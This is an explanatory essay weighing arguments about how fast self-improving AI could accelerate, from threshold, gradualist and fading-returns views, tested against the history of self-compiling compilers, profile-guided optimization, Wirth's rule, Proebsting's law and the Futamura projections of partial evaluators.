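Automation can speed up the ten-job project by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f), but in Davidson's model it speeds up research by at least that much, because plentiful AI work on some tasks can partly make up for scarce human work on others. Automating half of the tasks makes research between two and eight times as fast, depending on how many AIs are running. Across 10,000 simulations, the median time from 20% to 100% automation was 2.9 years. A tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5. Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after full automation.

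The result depends heavily on the size of the gap, and there was little evidence about how large it is. If automating everything took only 100 times as much effective compute as automating 20%, human investment alone could close the gap in two or three years. In the model, companies also put new AI to use at once, and people move straight to the remaining work. In practice, the remaining tasks may be ones only senior researchers can do, so the people whose work AI has taken over couldn't all help with them. Davidson thought such delays would make takeoff about 30% longer.

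The model also keeps the self-sustaining threshold. Once AI does all the research, human tasks no longer slow it down, and software progress keeps accelerating only if the returns ratio r is above 1. Davidson thought r was more likely than not to be above 1. A gradual speed-up can therefore end in explosive growth, but AI would already have transformed the world by the time that growth began.

### Chimpanzees and humans

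Davidson assumes that ability rises smoothly with effort. The best evidence against this is that chimpanzees and humans have similar brains but very different achievements. Yudkowsky argues roughly that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain design but far less than 10% of their effect on the world. Evolution had time to add only a modest number of genes, yet humans can do physics, chemistry and engineering, none of which they were selected for. Small changes to a design can therefore produce a large and general gain in ability, and AI developers might stumble on such a change.

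Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness. A trait that isn't being optimized can change abruptly as a side effect of other changes. AI developers optimize for usefulness directly, so if an easy change makes systems much more general, they should find it early, while the systems are still weak in other respects.

Both sides can accept that such changes exist. According to a comment on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the question is whether people would fail to find them. Yudkowsky thinks it "very plausibly true" that generality will appear in AI at an earlier and weaker stage than it did in primates. But he points out that developers could then give the new design 100 times as much computing power, and nothing in Christiano's answer implies that the next stage would take years.

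Christiano's answer weakens the comparison, because a blind process is a poor guide to how often a deliberate search misses something large. But his answer relies on developers searching well. Davidson put the probability of a substantial discontinuity around human-level ability at about 6%, where "substantial" meant that more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once. The record of automated search can help here because it shows whether long-studied designs still contain large, easy improvements that experts overlooked.

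### What gradualists expect from weak optimizers

On this view, weak optimizers should be useful long before they are intelligent. A compiler that gains a little from compiling itself and then stops improving has still sped up one part of the programmers' work, and they continue to do the rest. Gradualists therefore expect the gains from applying such an optimizer to itself to level off, as believers in a threshold do. They disagree with those believers about what happens as optimizers get better. Gradualists expect optimizers to start helping with AI design while their ability is still low, and expect that help to grow steadily, mostly through many small changes that other teams soon copy.

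Christiano's 2022 forecast allows a stricter test of the gradual view. He expected that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems will be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of other work a year. If a system doubled the pace of research while similar systems produced little of value elsewhere, that would be evidence against his view. So would a long series of increasingly capable optimizers that contributed nothing to their own design, followed by one that suddenly contributed a great deal.

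## The view that returns fade before growth can run away

People who hold this view accept that AI can improve itself, and some expect large gains. But they think k will fall below 1 before a system far surpasses its makers, so progress will level off or continue only as fast as outside resources allow. Their arguments rest on different premises, so refuting one may not refute the others.

### Each advance makes the next harder to understand

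In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that superhuman AI was a very long way off because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge to describe it, and their theories become more complicated. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* reprints a passage that uses the brain as the example. A computer processor has billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution has refined each neural circuit individually, and researchers find more variation the closer they look.

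The argument also needs the premise, excerpted in *Existential risk from AI*, that nobody can write the software for such an AI without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. This premise now looks weak. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists two other routes to the software, duplicating brains and creating something equivalent from scratch. Engineers built language models by something like the second route, training them on text without a detailed theory of how people think.

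A weaker claim still holds, which is that changing a design requires more knowledge of how its parts interact as the number of parts grows. This would apply to an AI redesigning itself. But complexity does not rise at every step. One of Kling's readers pointed out that the world was hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. An improver can also make progress without understanding a design, as long as a reliable evaluator rejects the bad changes.

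### Intelligence depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence depends on more than the brain. Children who grow up without human culture don't develop normal human abilities, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago had no books or mathematics to work with. In his view, most of our problem-solving ability lies in tools, language and institutions, so a better brain would soon be limited by its surroundings. In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he says that self-improvement is real, but that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

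The argument assumes that our surroundings, not our brains, now limit progress. Yudkowsky disputes this in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he founded. If AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast but their computers stayed the same, he guesses that progress might be only 50 times as fast, because they would spend much of their time waiting for experiments. But if brains were not a bottleneck at all, progress would not speed up. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything people had learned about the game.

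Go is a favorable case because a computer can simulate the whole game perfectly. AI researchers have to train models to find out what works, and that takes time and hardware. Chollet's argument therefore gives a good reason to expect research to speed up by less than thinking does, but it doesn't show that the speed-up in research will be small.

Chollet also draws evidence from the history of science. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he notes that the number of scientists grew roughly tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century and that their tools kept improving. Yet he judges that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent progress looks linear, but blames human bureaucracies, which a single AI would not have. He also rejects Chollet's claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice,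 pointing out that the world economy has done so. That is a fair counterexample, but the economy takes over 20 years to double, so it is hardly a precedent for runaway growth.

Chollet ran a simulation to explain the linear trend. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random required effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 units of effort each, and choose the remaining discoveries that together have the most impact. On average, the first researcher contributes 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concludes that impact falls exponentially, so exponential growth in effort yields only linear progress. He then imagines an AI that works faster as its knowledge grows, but whose discoveries each add less than the last by a constant factor. Its knowledge approaches a ceiling, and its rate of progress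 falls towards zero.

The simulation does not support that assumption. If impact fell by a constant factor, the third researcher would contribute about 120 points, not 246. The results are much closer to a square-root law, in which four times the effort gives twice the total impact. Given the first researcher's 801 points, that law predicts 332 and 255 for the next two. With square-root returns, an AI whose speed is proportional to its total discoveries makes steady progress with no outside help. In Chollet's set-up, this would continue until the AI had found about two-thirds of the field's total impact.

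After that, no discoveries remain in the field, because Chollet assumes their number is finite. He acknowledges that with an unlimited supply, progress would be proportional to effort and the same AI would grow exponentially. He also allows for breakthroughs that open new fields, but assumes those are finite too. If these assumptions are right, his argument for an eventual ceiling is sound, but nobody knows how many improvements to AI remain to be found.

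### The best ideas go first

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a related argument that does not assume a fixed number of discoveries. Researchers find the easiest ideas first, just as someone fishing in a pond catches the easiest fish first, so their productivity (results per unit of effort) eventually falls. Thorstad grants that AI would be better than people at keeping up with a growing body of knowledge. But he argues that the easy ideas run out no matter who is looking for them, and that even a slow decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds.

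He uses this argument against one of Bostrom's models, in which an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The model assumes that improvements get easier as the system becomes more intelligent. Bostrom based this on the fact that computing capacity had doubled every 18 months or so, and he supposed that the effort behind it had stayed roughly constant. But research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more on research.

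The same history provides the best objection to Thorstad. Productivity fell eighteenfold, but chips still improved exponentially because effort rose to compensate. Rising difficulty stops growth only if it rises faster than the effort available. Suppose productivity falls by 5% each round. If each round's gains raise the effort available for the next round by 6%, k is 1.06 × 0.95 = 1.007, and growth continues. If they raise it by only 5%, k is 0.9975, and the total levels off at 400 times the first round's gain. Deciding between these cases requires measuring both rates, which the returns ratio r is meant to summarize.

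The computer scientist Ramez Naam tried to show that the rising difficulty of design would prevent runaway growth in intelligence. In a passage that the essayist Gwern quotes, he supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. He concludes that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. But this overlooks the fact that the team built an AI twice as intelligent as itself. If a team with intelligence 1 can build an AI with intelligence 2, then that AI can manage a design twice as difficult, and its successor has intelligence 2√2, or about 2.83. The next two successors reach about 3.36 and 3.67, and the series approaches a limit of 4.

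So the returns do fade, though only after the AI has doubled its intelligence. The limit depends on giving every design the same amount of time and starting each one from scratch. If work on one design counts towards the next, intelligence rises at a steady rate without limit, even though the difficulty still rises with the square of intelligence.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance. For example, CITP, Princeton University's technology policy center, shows that the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. However, ratings are logarithmic, so the odds of winning grew exponentially. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that grows exponentially, and the odds of winning are one. But neither ratings nor odds measure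 how much better a system has become at designing AI, which is what k depends on.

His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Improving hardware means mining materials, building factories and generating power, and a single slow step can delay the whole process. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky objects that intelligent agents look for ways around such obstacles. He says this is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. This is a reason to doubt that bottlenecks last forever, but getting around them can take years. Thorstad's case is strongest against growth that is very fast and sustained through many orders of magnitude. He allows that productivity may hold steady or even rise early on, so his argument is compatible with a large initial burst.

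### Limits on what any program can do

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, collects limits from physics and the theory of computation. The speed of light and the supply of matter and energy restrict how much any computer can do. Some problems have no general solution, and others, such as checkers, leave no room for improvement once solved. If intelligence has an upper limit, Yampolskiy expects self-improving systems with different starting designs to converge on the same design, the smallest program that reaches the limit.

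These limits imply a ceiling if intelligence is bounded, but the argument for fading returns holds only if the ceiling is low. Yampolskiy thinks we are "probably very far" from it, and that a system approaching it would look superintelligent to us. Yudkowsky calls the mistaken inference "bounded, therefore harmless", and gives the example of a supernova, which is dangerous even though its heat is finite.

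Yampolskiy describes a proof by Matt Mahoney that sets a tighter limit. If each version of a program produces the next without outside input, the information in the nth version can grow no faster than log n. This is because the original program and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits, are enough to specify the millionth version. But information here means the length of the shortest description, and a program with a short description can be very capable. AlphaGo Zero started from the rules of Go and a learning procedure, and became far stronger without using any human games. The proof also does not apply to an AI that reads, runs experiments or talks to people.

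Yampolskiy also attempts a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. He argues that if a program can rewrite itself to solve a problem, the rewriting is part of its solution, so it could already solve the problem. By that reasoning, a child who will one day learn calculus can already do it. The argument does not account for how long a solution takes, and a system that solves the same problems much faster has improved in a way that matters for takeoff.

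The practical obstacles he raises are more serious. Small errors that do no immediate harm are hard to detect, and they may build up over generations until the system misjudges its own successors. A system may also become too complex to analyze itself, even if it understood itself at the start. Better testing and modular design could reduce both problems, but would take some effort away from improvements. We would again need measurements to tell whether that effort grows faster than the benefits.

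### Friction between agents

Lambert accepts that language models are becoming central to AI development, and expects them to automate much of the engineering and many small experiments. But he expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect, because the self-improvement loop loses efficiency as it grows.

Lambert's main premise is that extra agents add less and less. A researcher gains a great deal from directing three or four agents, and some can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. He expects AI models that direct other agents to run into the same problem. Similar models also tend to have the same ideas. If each agent picks one idea at random from the same list of 100, ten agents will try about ten different ideas and 100 agents will try about 63. A thousand agents will try practically all of them, so the last 900 agents add only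 about 37 ideas.

Lambert adds that agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers have to make many ideas work together. As a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, he saw great excitement about automated searches for better models, but those searches never changed his job. He also doubts that companies will let AI run experiments costing billions of dollars without human control.

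The best objection is that self-improvement can produce better agents as well as more of them. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. The MIRI reply uses the game as evidence that human minds combine inefficiently, which supports Lambert's point about the number of agents. But the game also shows that one better player can beat thousands of weaker ones. So Lambert's conclusion holds only if AI remains worse than the best researchers at choosing what to work on.

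Friction also does not imply that returns fade. A loop that wastes nine-tenths of its effort can still sustain itself if the remaining tenth is productive enough. k falls below 1 only if the losses grow faster than the gains. A reader at Interconnects, the newsletter that published the essay, similarly objected that Lambert describes structural bottlenecks rather than "lossy" improvement. Lambert does show that 10,000 agents are worth much less than 10,000 independent researchers, so forecasts that only count agents will overestimate the speed of research.

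### Shrinking gains at every level of ability

If these arguments are right, a self-improving system should make measurable gains that shrink each round, as long as the people and computing power supporting it stay the same. In Yampolskiy's example, a supercompiler applied to itself might become 20% faster the first time, 3% faster the second, and soon no faster at all. If each later gain kept the same ratio to the one before, k would be 0.15 and the total gain would be about 24%.

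Weak optimizers would stall on both the threshold view and the fading-returns view. On the threshold view, stronger optimizers would keep improving for longer, and strong enough ones would not stall. On the fading-returns view, stronger optimizers may begin with larger gains, but those gains would also shrink. Slow progress in a field is only indirect evidence for the fading-returns view. Proebsting's law is the observation that compiler research doubles the speed of programs only about every 18 years, but it describes what people achieve by improving compilers, not what compilers achieve by improving themselves.

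There would be strong evidence against the view if, over many rounds with fixed outside resources, each round gained at least as much as the last on tasks that played no part in selection. The view is hard to refute early because Thorstad and Chollet both allow for rapid growth at the start, so returns could still fade after a short run of such gains.

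## What happens when a compiler compiles itself

Compilers are the oldest programs that people regularly run on their own source code. An ordinary compiler reaches a fixed point after one useful round of this, largely regardless of how good the compiler is.

### Three builds of the same source code

GCC, a free compiler in wide use since the 1980s, is self-hosting, which means it can compile its own source code. Anyone building a new version needs an older compiler to start from. By default, according to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, the build then goes through three stages:

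1. The old compiler translates the new source code, which produces stage 1.
2. Stage 1 translates the same source code, which produces stage 2.
3. Stage 2 translates it once more, which produces stage 3.

Stages 2 and 3 should match byte for byte, apart from debugging information, because the choices a compiler makes when it translates a program depend only on the compiler's own source code. Which compiler built it affects how well its machine code runs, but not those choices.

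| | Choices that shaped its machine code | Choices it makes when it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | old compiler's | new compiler's |
| Stage 2 | new compiler's | new compiler's |
| Stage 3 | new compiler's | new compiler's |

A correct compiler preserves the meaning of any program it translates, including another compiler. Stages 1 and 2 therefore give the same output for the same input, although they may run at very different speeds. When each compiles GCC's source code, stage 1 produces stage 2, stage 2 produces stage 3, and the two results are identical. Any later stages would be identical too.

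Only the first round of self-compilation makes the compiler faster, but the speedup can be large. According to GCC's installation guide, if the old compiler is a version of GCC, stage 1 is unoptimized by default, so stage 2 should run much faster. As a rough indication of the gain, *On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) reports that a benchmark version of GCC ran 2.8 times as fast with optimization as without on a workstation of the time, though a different compiler had done the optimizing.

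Engineers run the third stage as a test. If it differs from the second, stage 2 has probably mistranslated GCC, and according to the guide, users should report a potentially serious bug. The test in this loop passes a build only if the last round left the compiler unchanged.

*Sustained Strong Recursion* tests for feedback by boosting an input and checking whether progress speeds up. GCC fails this test because, on a computer ten times as fast, it produces exactly the same files in a tenth of the time.

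### A compiler that runs out of time

Yudkowsky's exception was a compiler that searches for speedups until a deadline, so a faster copy completes more of the search. In his example, a first gain of 20% leads to a total gain that approaches 25%.

To see where that limit comes from, let s be the compiler's speed relative to the original. Every version starts from the same source code, so the speed of the next version is

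1 + 0.2s.

The speed levels off where s = 1 + 0.2s, at s = 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. The limit is finite because each unit of extra speed adds only a fifth of a unit more. If the original search had doubled the compiler's speed, the rule would be 1 + s, and the speed would rise to 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on without levelling off.

Even 25% is generous, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, because a sensible search tries the most promising changes first. If speedups grow with the square root of search time instead of in proportion to it, the speed rises from 1.20 to 1.219 and levels off at 1.221, and k is about 0.1 rather than 0.2.

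Lopes and Regehr (2018) write in *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* that a compiler should ideally continue until it has made every obviously desirable change, but rarely has time to. GCC can't be using elapsed time to decide when to stop, because its slow stage 1 and fast stage 2 would then produce different files. The cut-offs must be part of its source code, so when GCC gets faster, it compiles users' programs sooner but doesn't search any further for improvements.

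People can change the source code to use the saved time for more search, and over the years they have used much more time than they saved. The blog post *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), which shares its title with Scott's paper, compared the 2010 and 2020 versions of LLVM, the compiler framework behind the C and C++ compiler Clang. At the higher optimization levels, the newer version took 2.2 times as long to compile a graphics library, and most of the resulting code ran 10–20% faster. With optimization off, it took only 13% longer, so most of the extra time went into optimizing.

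The LLVM figures allow a rough estimate of k for a time-limited compiler. If 2.2 times the search makes code 10–20% faster, then 20% more search makes it about 2–4% faster, which puts k between 0.1 and 0.2. The true value is probably lower, because some of the speedup came from a decade of new ideas from LLVM's engineers rather than from more search.

### Data about the compiler's own runs

Profile-guided optimization measures which parts of a compiler run most often, which its source code does not show. An engineer builds a copy of the compiler that counts how often each branch in its code goes each way, runs this copy on typical work, often compiling the compiler itself, and then rebuilds the compiler using the counts. GCC's guide reports a speedup of about 7% from this with version 3.3, and LLVM's guide cites users whose compile times fell by 20%.

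LLVM's *Optimizing Clang* gives an example in which several versions of Clang each build Clang. The second version adds profile data and link-time optimization, which optimizes across source files. The third adds BOLT, a tool from Facebook that rearranges a finished program's machine code.

| Version of Clang | Seconds to build Clang | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain optimized build | 253.32 | 1.00 |
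| With profile data and link-time optimization | 202.72 | 1.25 |
| With BOLT as well | 180.11 | 1.41 |

*BOLT* (Panchenko, Auler and colleagues, 2018) reports similar gains. The BOLT optimizer made Clang 15.0% faster on a full build even after profile-guided and link-time optimization, and made a profile-guided GCC 7.45% faster. The largest gain was 52.1%, on a compiler built without either method. In the optimized Clang, the number of instructions executed fell by only 0.7%, but the number of jumps to another part of the code fell by 44.3%, so the processor could more often read instructions in sequence.

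The profile-guided compiler had the same kind of data but missed this because its counts were attached to the source code. Suppose a small function contains a branch that nearly always goes left when called from one part of the program and right when called from another. The source-level counts show an even split, so neither layout looks better. By the time BOLT runs, the compiler has often copied the function into each place that calls it, and each copy has its own clear pattern. Panchenko and colleagues found a case in Clang's own code, which Clang had compiled with profile data, where a block that never ran sat between two of the busiest.

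So a fixed point need not be an optimum. A plain build of Clang gains nothing from compiling itself again, yet it could still become 41% faster. Finding those improvements took new information and engineers who thought of a new way to use it. This matters for the view that returns fade, because a compiler can stall while plenty of improvements remain.

These gains don't repeat either. The faster Clang goes through the same steps as the slower one, so a second profile of the same work would record the same branch counts and lead to the same layout. The fall from a 25% speedup to a further 13% doesn't measure k, because people designed the two methods separately, without using either one to invent the other.

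The gains are also smaller when the compiler builds other programs. BOLT used a profile recorded while building Clang, and it cut the time for that build by 11%. When LLVM's engineers used the same compiler to build the database program mysqld, it saved 7%. A profile that also covered mysqld raised the saving to 8%.

Even so, methods like these easily pass the entry threshold. In *Building a Host-Tuned GCC to Make GCC Compile Faster*, the programmer peter0x44 built GCC 16 with profile data and several other optimizations, which took 72 minutes on a laptop. According to daily.dev's summary, compile times improved by 12–24% over the standard version for one Linux system. At that rate, the new compiler saves as much time as it took to build after five to ten hours of compiling.

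### Wirth's rule

Niklaus Wirth, the creator of the programming language Pascal, used self-compilation to decide which optimizations to keep. According to *Oberon*, Franz's memoir of working in Wirth's group, an optimization could stay only if it made the compiler compile itself faster, after counting the time needed to compile and run the optimization's own code.

For example, suppose a new optimization adds 3% to the compiler's work and makes its machine code 2% faster. Self-compilation now takes 1.03/1.02 = 1.01 times as long, so the optimization is rejected. With a 5% speedup, the ratio would be 0.98 and the optimization would be kept. This directly tests the entry threshold, with the added work and the time saved both measured in seconds.

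Wirth applied the rule to his group's best work. The compiler stored a program's names in a sorted tree, which made them quick to look up. He decided that a typical program had too few names in any one place to justify the tree, and replaced it with a plain list. His doctoral students, including Franz, were horrified, but the new compiler was smaller and faster.

The rule's weakness is that it keeps only optimizations that help compilers, and compilers do little numerical work. In Scott's measurements, optimization made GCC 2.8 times as fast but made one scientific program 17.3 times as fast. Wirth's rule would reject an optimization that greatly sped up the scientific program but did nothing for the compiler. By Franz's account, compilers in Wirth's style translated programs far faster than the computer manufacturers' own compilers did, but on newer processors the code they produced wasn't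 quite as good. Wirth or his students also proposed every change, and the compiler served only as the test.

### Proebsting's law

If self-compilation stops after one round, further progress has to come from people who write better optimizations. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated the speed of that progress. His method, reproduced in the blog post *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* (2005), is to run some programs with and without optimization and treat the ratio of the running times as the total gain from optimization research. He assumed a ratio of about 4 and 36 years of research. A factor of 4 is two doublings, so compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years, or increase it by 4% a year. He was parodying the version of Moore's law in which hardware performance doubles every 18 months. Scott notes that Proebsting picked the 4 and the 36 to make the joke work.

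Scott then ran the experiment and found an average ratio of 3.3 on eight ordinary programs and 8.1 on nine scientific ones. These ratios work out to annual gains since 1955 of a little under 3% for the first group and a little under 5% for the second, so the joke was about right. Hardware was improving by about 60% a year at the time.

However, Lopes and Regehr point out that "unoptimized" has no objective meaning. Scott acknowledged that his compiler still cleaned up its code with optimization switched off, which makes the ratio too small. A better method is to compile the same program with an old compiler and a new one, as the 2022 blog post did. Its two versions of LLVM were ten and a half years apart, a period over which Proebsting's law predicts a speedup of 50%. The measured speedup was 10–20%, which implies that performance doubles about every 50 years. The test took an evening and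 covered only one library, which its author had already tuned by hand, so it may well understate the gains elsewhere. But Lopes and Regehr also think that 4% a year is probably too high.

Self-hosting compilers compiled themselves throughout this period, but they still improved slowly. This doesn't show that good optimizations are scarce, because compiler teams also have to fix bugs and support new languages and processors. Lopes and Regehr argue that economics determines what gets done. The law measures what people found with the effort they could spare, and they might have found more with much more effort.

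### The full-employment theorem

No compiler can always produce the shortest program with the same behaviour as the original. Compiler writers jokingly call this result the full-employment theorem, because it means their work will never be finished.

No compiler can always produce the shortest equivalent of the program it is given. If a program that reads and prints nothing runs forever, its shortest equivalent is a single instruction that jumps to itself. If it eventually stops, its shortest equivalent is a program that stops at once. The compiler's output would therefore show whether the original program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case.

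For every compiler there is some program, P, that it leaves longer than necessary. An engineer who knows a shorter version of P can build a better compiler. The new compiler checks whether its input is P, outputs the shorter version if so, and otherwise behaves as the old one did. It also leaves some program longer than necessary, so the process can go on forever.

Returns can still fade even though improvements never run out. The improvement the theorem guarantees is nearly worthless, because the new compiler does better on only one program, P, out of infinitely many, and spends slightly longer on every other program to check that it isn't P. The theorem sets no minimum size for the next gain and no maximum on the work needed to find it. The total gain can therefore stay finite even if improvements continue forever, as it does when each gain is half the previous one.

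### The gain per round when the choices stay the same

For an ordinary compiler, k is exactly zero. Stage 2 may run 2.8 times as fast as stage 1, but the added speed allows no further improvement in stage 3. Even a compiler that made itself a thousand times faster would reach the same fixed point one round later, because it would still generate the same code from the same source.

Speed can raise k above zero only if the saved time is used to make better choices. A time-limited compiler does this automatically, but k is still only about 0.2 at best. Compiler engineers can also use the time they save to make better choices. If they spend a tenth of their day waiting for builds, the fastest Clang in LLVM's example, with its 41% speedup, saves them only about 3% of the day.

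The same reasoning applies to an AI system that finds a way to run itself on half the compute while giving the same answers. Whether that gain leads to another depends on what the system finds with twice as many attempts. A compiler's choices can change too, as when engineers ran the superoptimizer Souper on Clang's own code to look for simplifications that LLVM had missed.

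## What happens when program specializers and supercompilers are applied to themselves

A partial evaluator, also called a program specializer, takes a program and part of that program's input, and produces a version of the program that works only for that part. Because it is given some of the data the program will run on, which an ordinary compiler is not, self-application goes further than it does with a compiler, yielding two new kinds of program before it reaches a fixed point.

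### Running a program on part of its input

Suppose a program power(x, n) multiplies x by itself n times, using three rules:

- If n is 0, the answer is 1.
- If n is even, the answer is the square of power(x, n/2).
- If n is odd, the answer is x times power(x, n − 1).

If n is always 3, a specializer can apply the rules without knowing x. Since 3 is odd, power(x, 3) is x times power(x, 2). Since 2 is even, power(x, 2) is the square of power(x, 1), which is just x. The specialized program is

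power3(x) = x · x²

Specialization has removed all the tests on n and left two multiplications. Knowing x but not n would hardly help, because every decision in the program depends on n. *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation* (Jones, Gomard and Sestoft, 1993) gives the same example with n = 5 and lists practical uses, such as specializing a graphics program to a single scene.

Kleene had proved by 1952 that specialization is always possible. But his method attached the known input to the program, which made the program slower. Practical specializers instead try to carry out as much of the program as possible in advance.

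### Three projections

In 1971 the computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura realized that a specializer is a program with two inputs, so it can specialize itself. If we call the specializer mix, then mix(p, a) is the program it produces from a program p and a known input a. By definition, running mix(p, a) on the remaining input b gives the same answer as running p on both a and b.

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs directly, without first translating them. Its two inputs are a source program and that program's data. Three equations follow, known as the Futamura projections:

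1. compiled program = mix(interpreter, source program)
2. compiler = mix(mix, interpreter)
3. compiler generator = mix(mix, mix)

In the first equation, mix specializes an interpreter to one source program. The result needs only the data and gives the same answers as the source program, so it is a compiled version of that program. In the second, mix specializes a copy of itself to one interpreter. The result is a compiler, because it turns any source program into a compiled one. In the third, mix specializes a copy of itself to mix, and the result turns any interpreter into a compiler. Futamura published the first two equations, and groups in Sweden and the Soviet Union found the third in the 1970s.

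### What it took to make self-application work

Nobody had carried out the second or third projection when Neil Jones and a student, Harald Søndergaard, began work on Mix at the University of Copenhagen in December 1983. Jones hoped to have it working by mid-January. Another student, Peter Sestoft, joined them in early 1984. Sestoft and Søndergaard (2024) recall in *The Genesis of Mix* that the first half of that year was mostly frustrating.

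The team suspected that earlier projects had failed because their programming languages were too large, so they designed a very small one. At first the language had no names, and a program could refer to only one function and one parameter at a time. This made experiments so slow that in the summer of 1984 they switched to a small subset of Lisp with named functions.

The harder problem was function calls. At each call, a specializer must either continue into the function or leave the call in its output. The team tried increasingly complicated rules for deciding this during specialization, but when Mix ran on itself, it either never finished or did too little of the work in advance.

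The solution was to mark beforehand which parts of the program depend only on known input. In the first version, which the team published in 1985, people supplied some of these annotations. A later version worked them out automatically, in a step called binding-time analysis.

Jones and colleagues explain why annotations helped. When mix specializes itself to an interpreter, the source program is not yet available, and without annotations mix cannot determine that the program will arrive before the data. The compiler it produces must therefore also handle the case where the data are known and the program is not, although nobody wants to use it that way. As a result, the compiler keeps checking whether each value is known. Annotations settle these questions while mix is producing the compiler, so the compiler doesn't need the checks. When a researcher converted a later version of Mix to make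 its decisions during specialization, the compilers it generated became two to three times larger and two to six times slower.

The team had made self-application work partly by making the specializer less flexible. The annotations fixed each decision before the compiler received any source program, so the generated compilers missed simple optimizations such as replacing 1 + 2 with 3.

### A tenfold gain that does not multiply

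Jones and colleagues timed all three projections with a 65-line specializer for a simple language. They used an interpreter for Turing machines and a four-line Turing machine program. Each job could be done in two ways, and the faster way used a program that specialization had produced.

| Job | Slower way | Faster way | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the program | interpreter, 0.085 s | compiled program, 0.010 s | 8.5 |
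| Compile the program | mix, 2.63 s | compiler, 0.27 s | 9.7 |
| Produce the compiler | mix, 28.90 s | compiler generator, 3.37 s | 8.6 |
| Produce the compiler generator | mix, 59.30 s | compiler generator, 7.13 s | 8.3 |

Applying mix to itself is well past the entry threshold for anyone with enough programs to compile. Producing the compiler with mix takes 28.90 seconds and saves 2.36 seconds per program, so there is a net saving of time by the thirteenth program. Producing the compiler generator takes 59.30 seconds and saves about 25.5 seconds per compiler, so there is a net saving by the third compiler.

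The ratios are probably similar because the same kind of overhead disappears each time. Simple interpreters often take about ten times as long as compiled code because they decode each instruction every time they run it. A specializer also contains an interpreter, which runs the known parts of a program. Specializing the specializer to a particular program removes most of that overhead, but this can only be done once.

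The gains do not multiply either, because each projection speeds up a different job and does not make the next speedup larger. The compiler works 9.7 times as fast as mix, but it produces the same compiled program, which still takes 0.010 seconds to run.

### Why a fourth projection adds nothing

The obvious next step is to give the compiler generator its own specializer as input. Call the generator cogen, so that cogen = mix(mix, mix). By the definition of mix, running cogen on mix gives the same result as running mix on mix and mix. So

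cogen(mix) = mix(mix, mix) = cogen

and the generator has reproduced itself. This is the fourth job in the table, where it took 7.13 seconds.

Glück (2009), in *Is There a Fourth Futamura Projection?*, proves that every compiler generator made by the third projection reproduces itself, even if the specializer simplifies nothing. As with the quine, self-reproduction is therefore not evidence of ability. The speedup from it ranges from 1.6 for the original Mix to 8.3 for the specializer in the table.

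According to Futamura, the projections stop because no known input is left to specialize on. The first fixes the source program, the second fixes the interpreter, and the third fixes the specializer itself.

The series can change again if somebody supplies a different specializer, such as a better one called mix2. The old generator turns mix2 into a new generator, which is then given mix2 again, and so on. After three rounds, the result is exactly mix2(mix2, mix2), the generator that mix2 would have made by specializing itself, and a fourth round changes nothing. Glueck tested this method in *Bootstrapping compiler generators from partial evaluators* and found that it gave the same result as the third projection in less time.

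Glück shows that each generator depends only on the last three specializers supplied, so earlier rounds give no lasting advantage. The series produces new generators as long as it receives new specializers, and otherwise repeats old ones. Nothing in the loop proposes a better specializer, so lasting progress must come from the people who write them.

### How a supercompiler removes work

A partial evaluator is of little use when none of the input is known. Valentin Turchin, who developed supercompilation in Moscow in the 1970s, wanted a method that could improve a program even in that case. A supercompiler does this by running the program on unknown inputs.

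The program sum(double(list)) doubles every number in a list and then adds up the results. As written, it builds a second list of doubled numbers, reads it once and throws it away. A supercompiler can remove the second list in two steps.

**Driving** means running the program with the list unknown, and splitting into cases whenever the next step depends on it. If the list is empty, the answer is 0. If it starts with a number x followed by the rest of the list, the program doubles x and has to add it to whatever comes next:

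sum(double(x, rest)) = 2x + sum(double(rest))

**Folding** means recognizing a situation that has come up before. The expression sum(double(rest)) has the same form as the original, with a shorter list. The supercompiler gives this form a name, f, and replaces the repeated expression with a call to f:

- f(empty list) = 0
- f(x, rest) = 2x + f(rest)

The new program goes through the list once and never builds a second list. A partial evaluator that relied on known values could not have done this, because no values were known.

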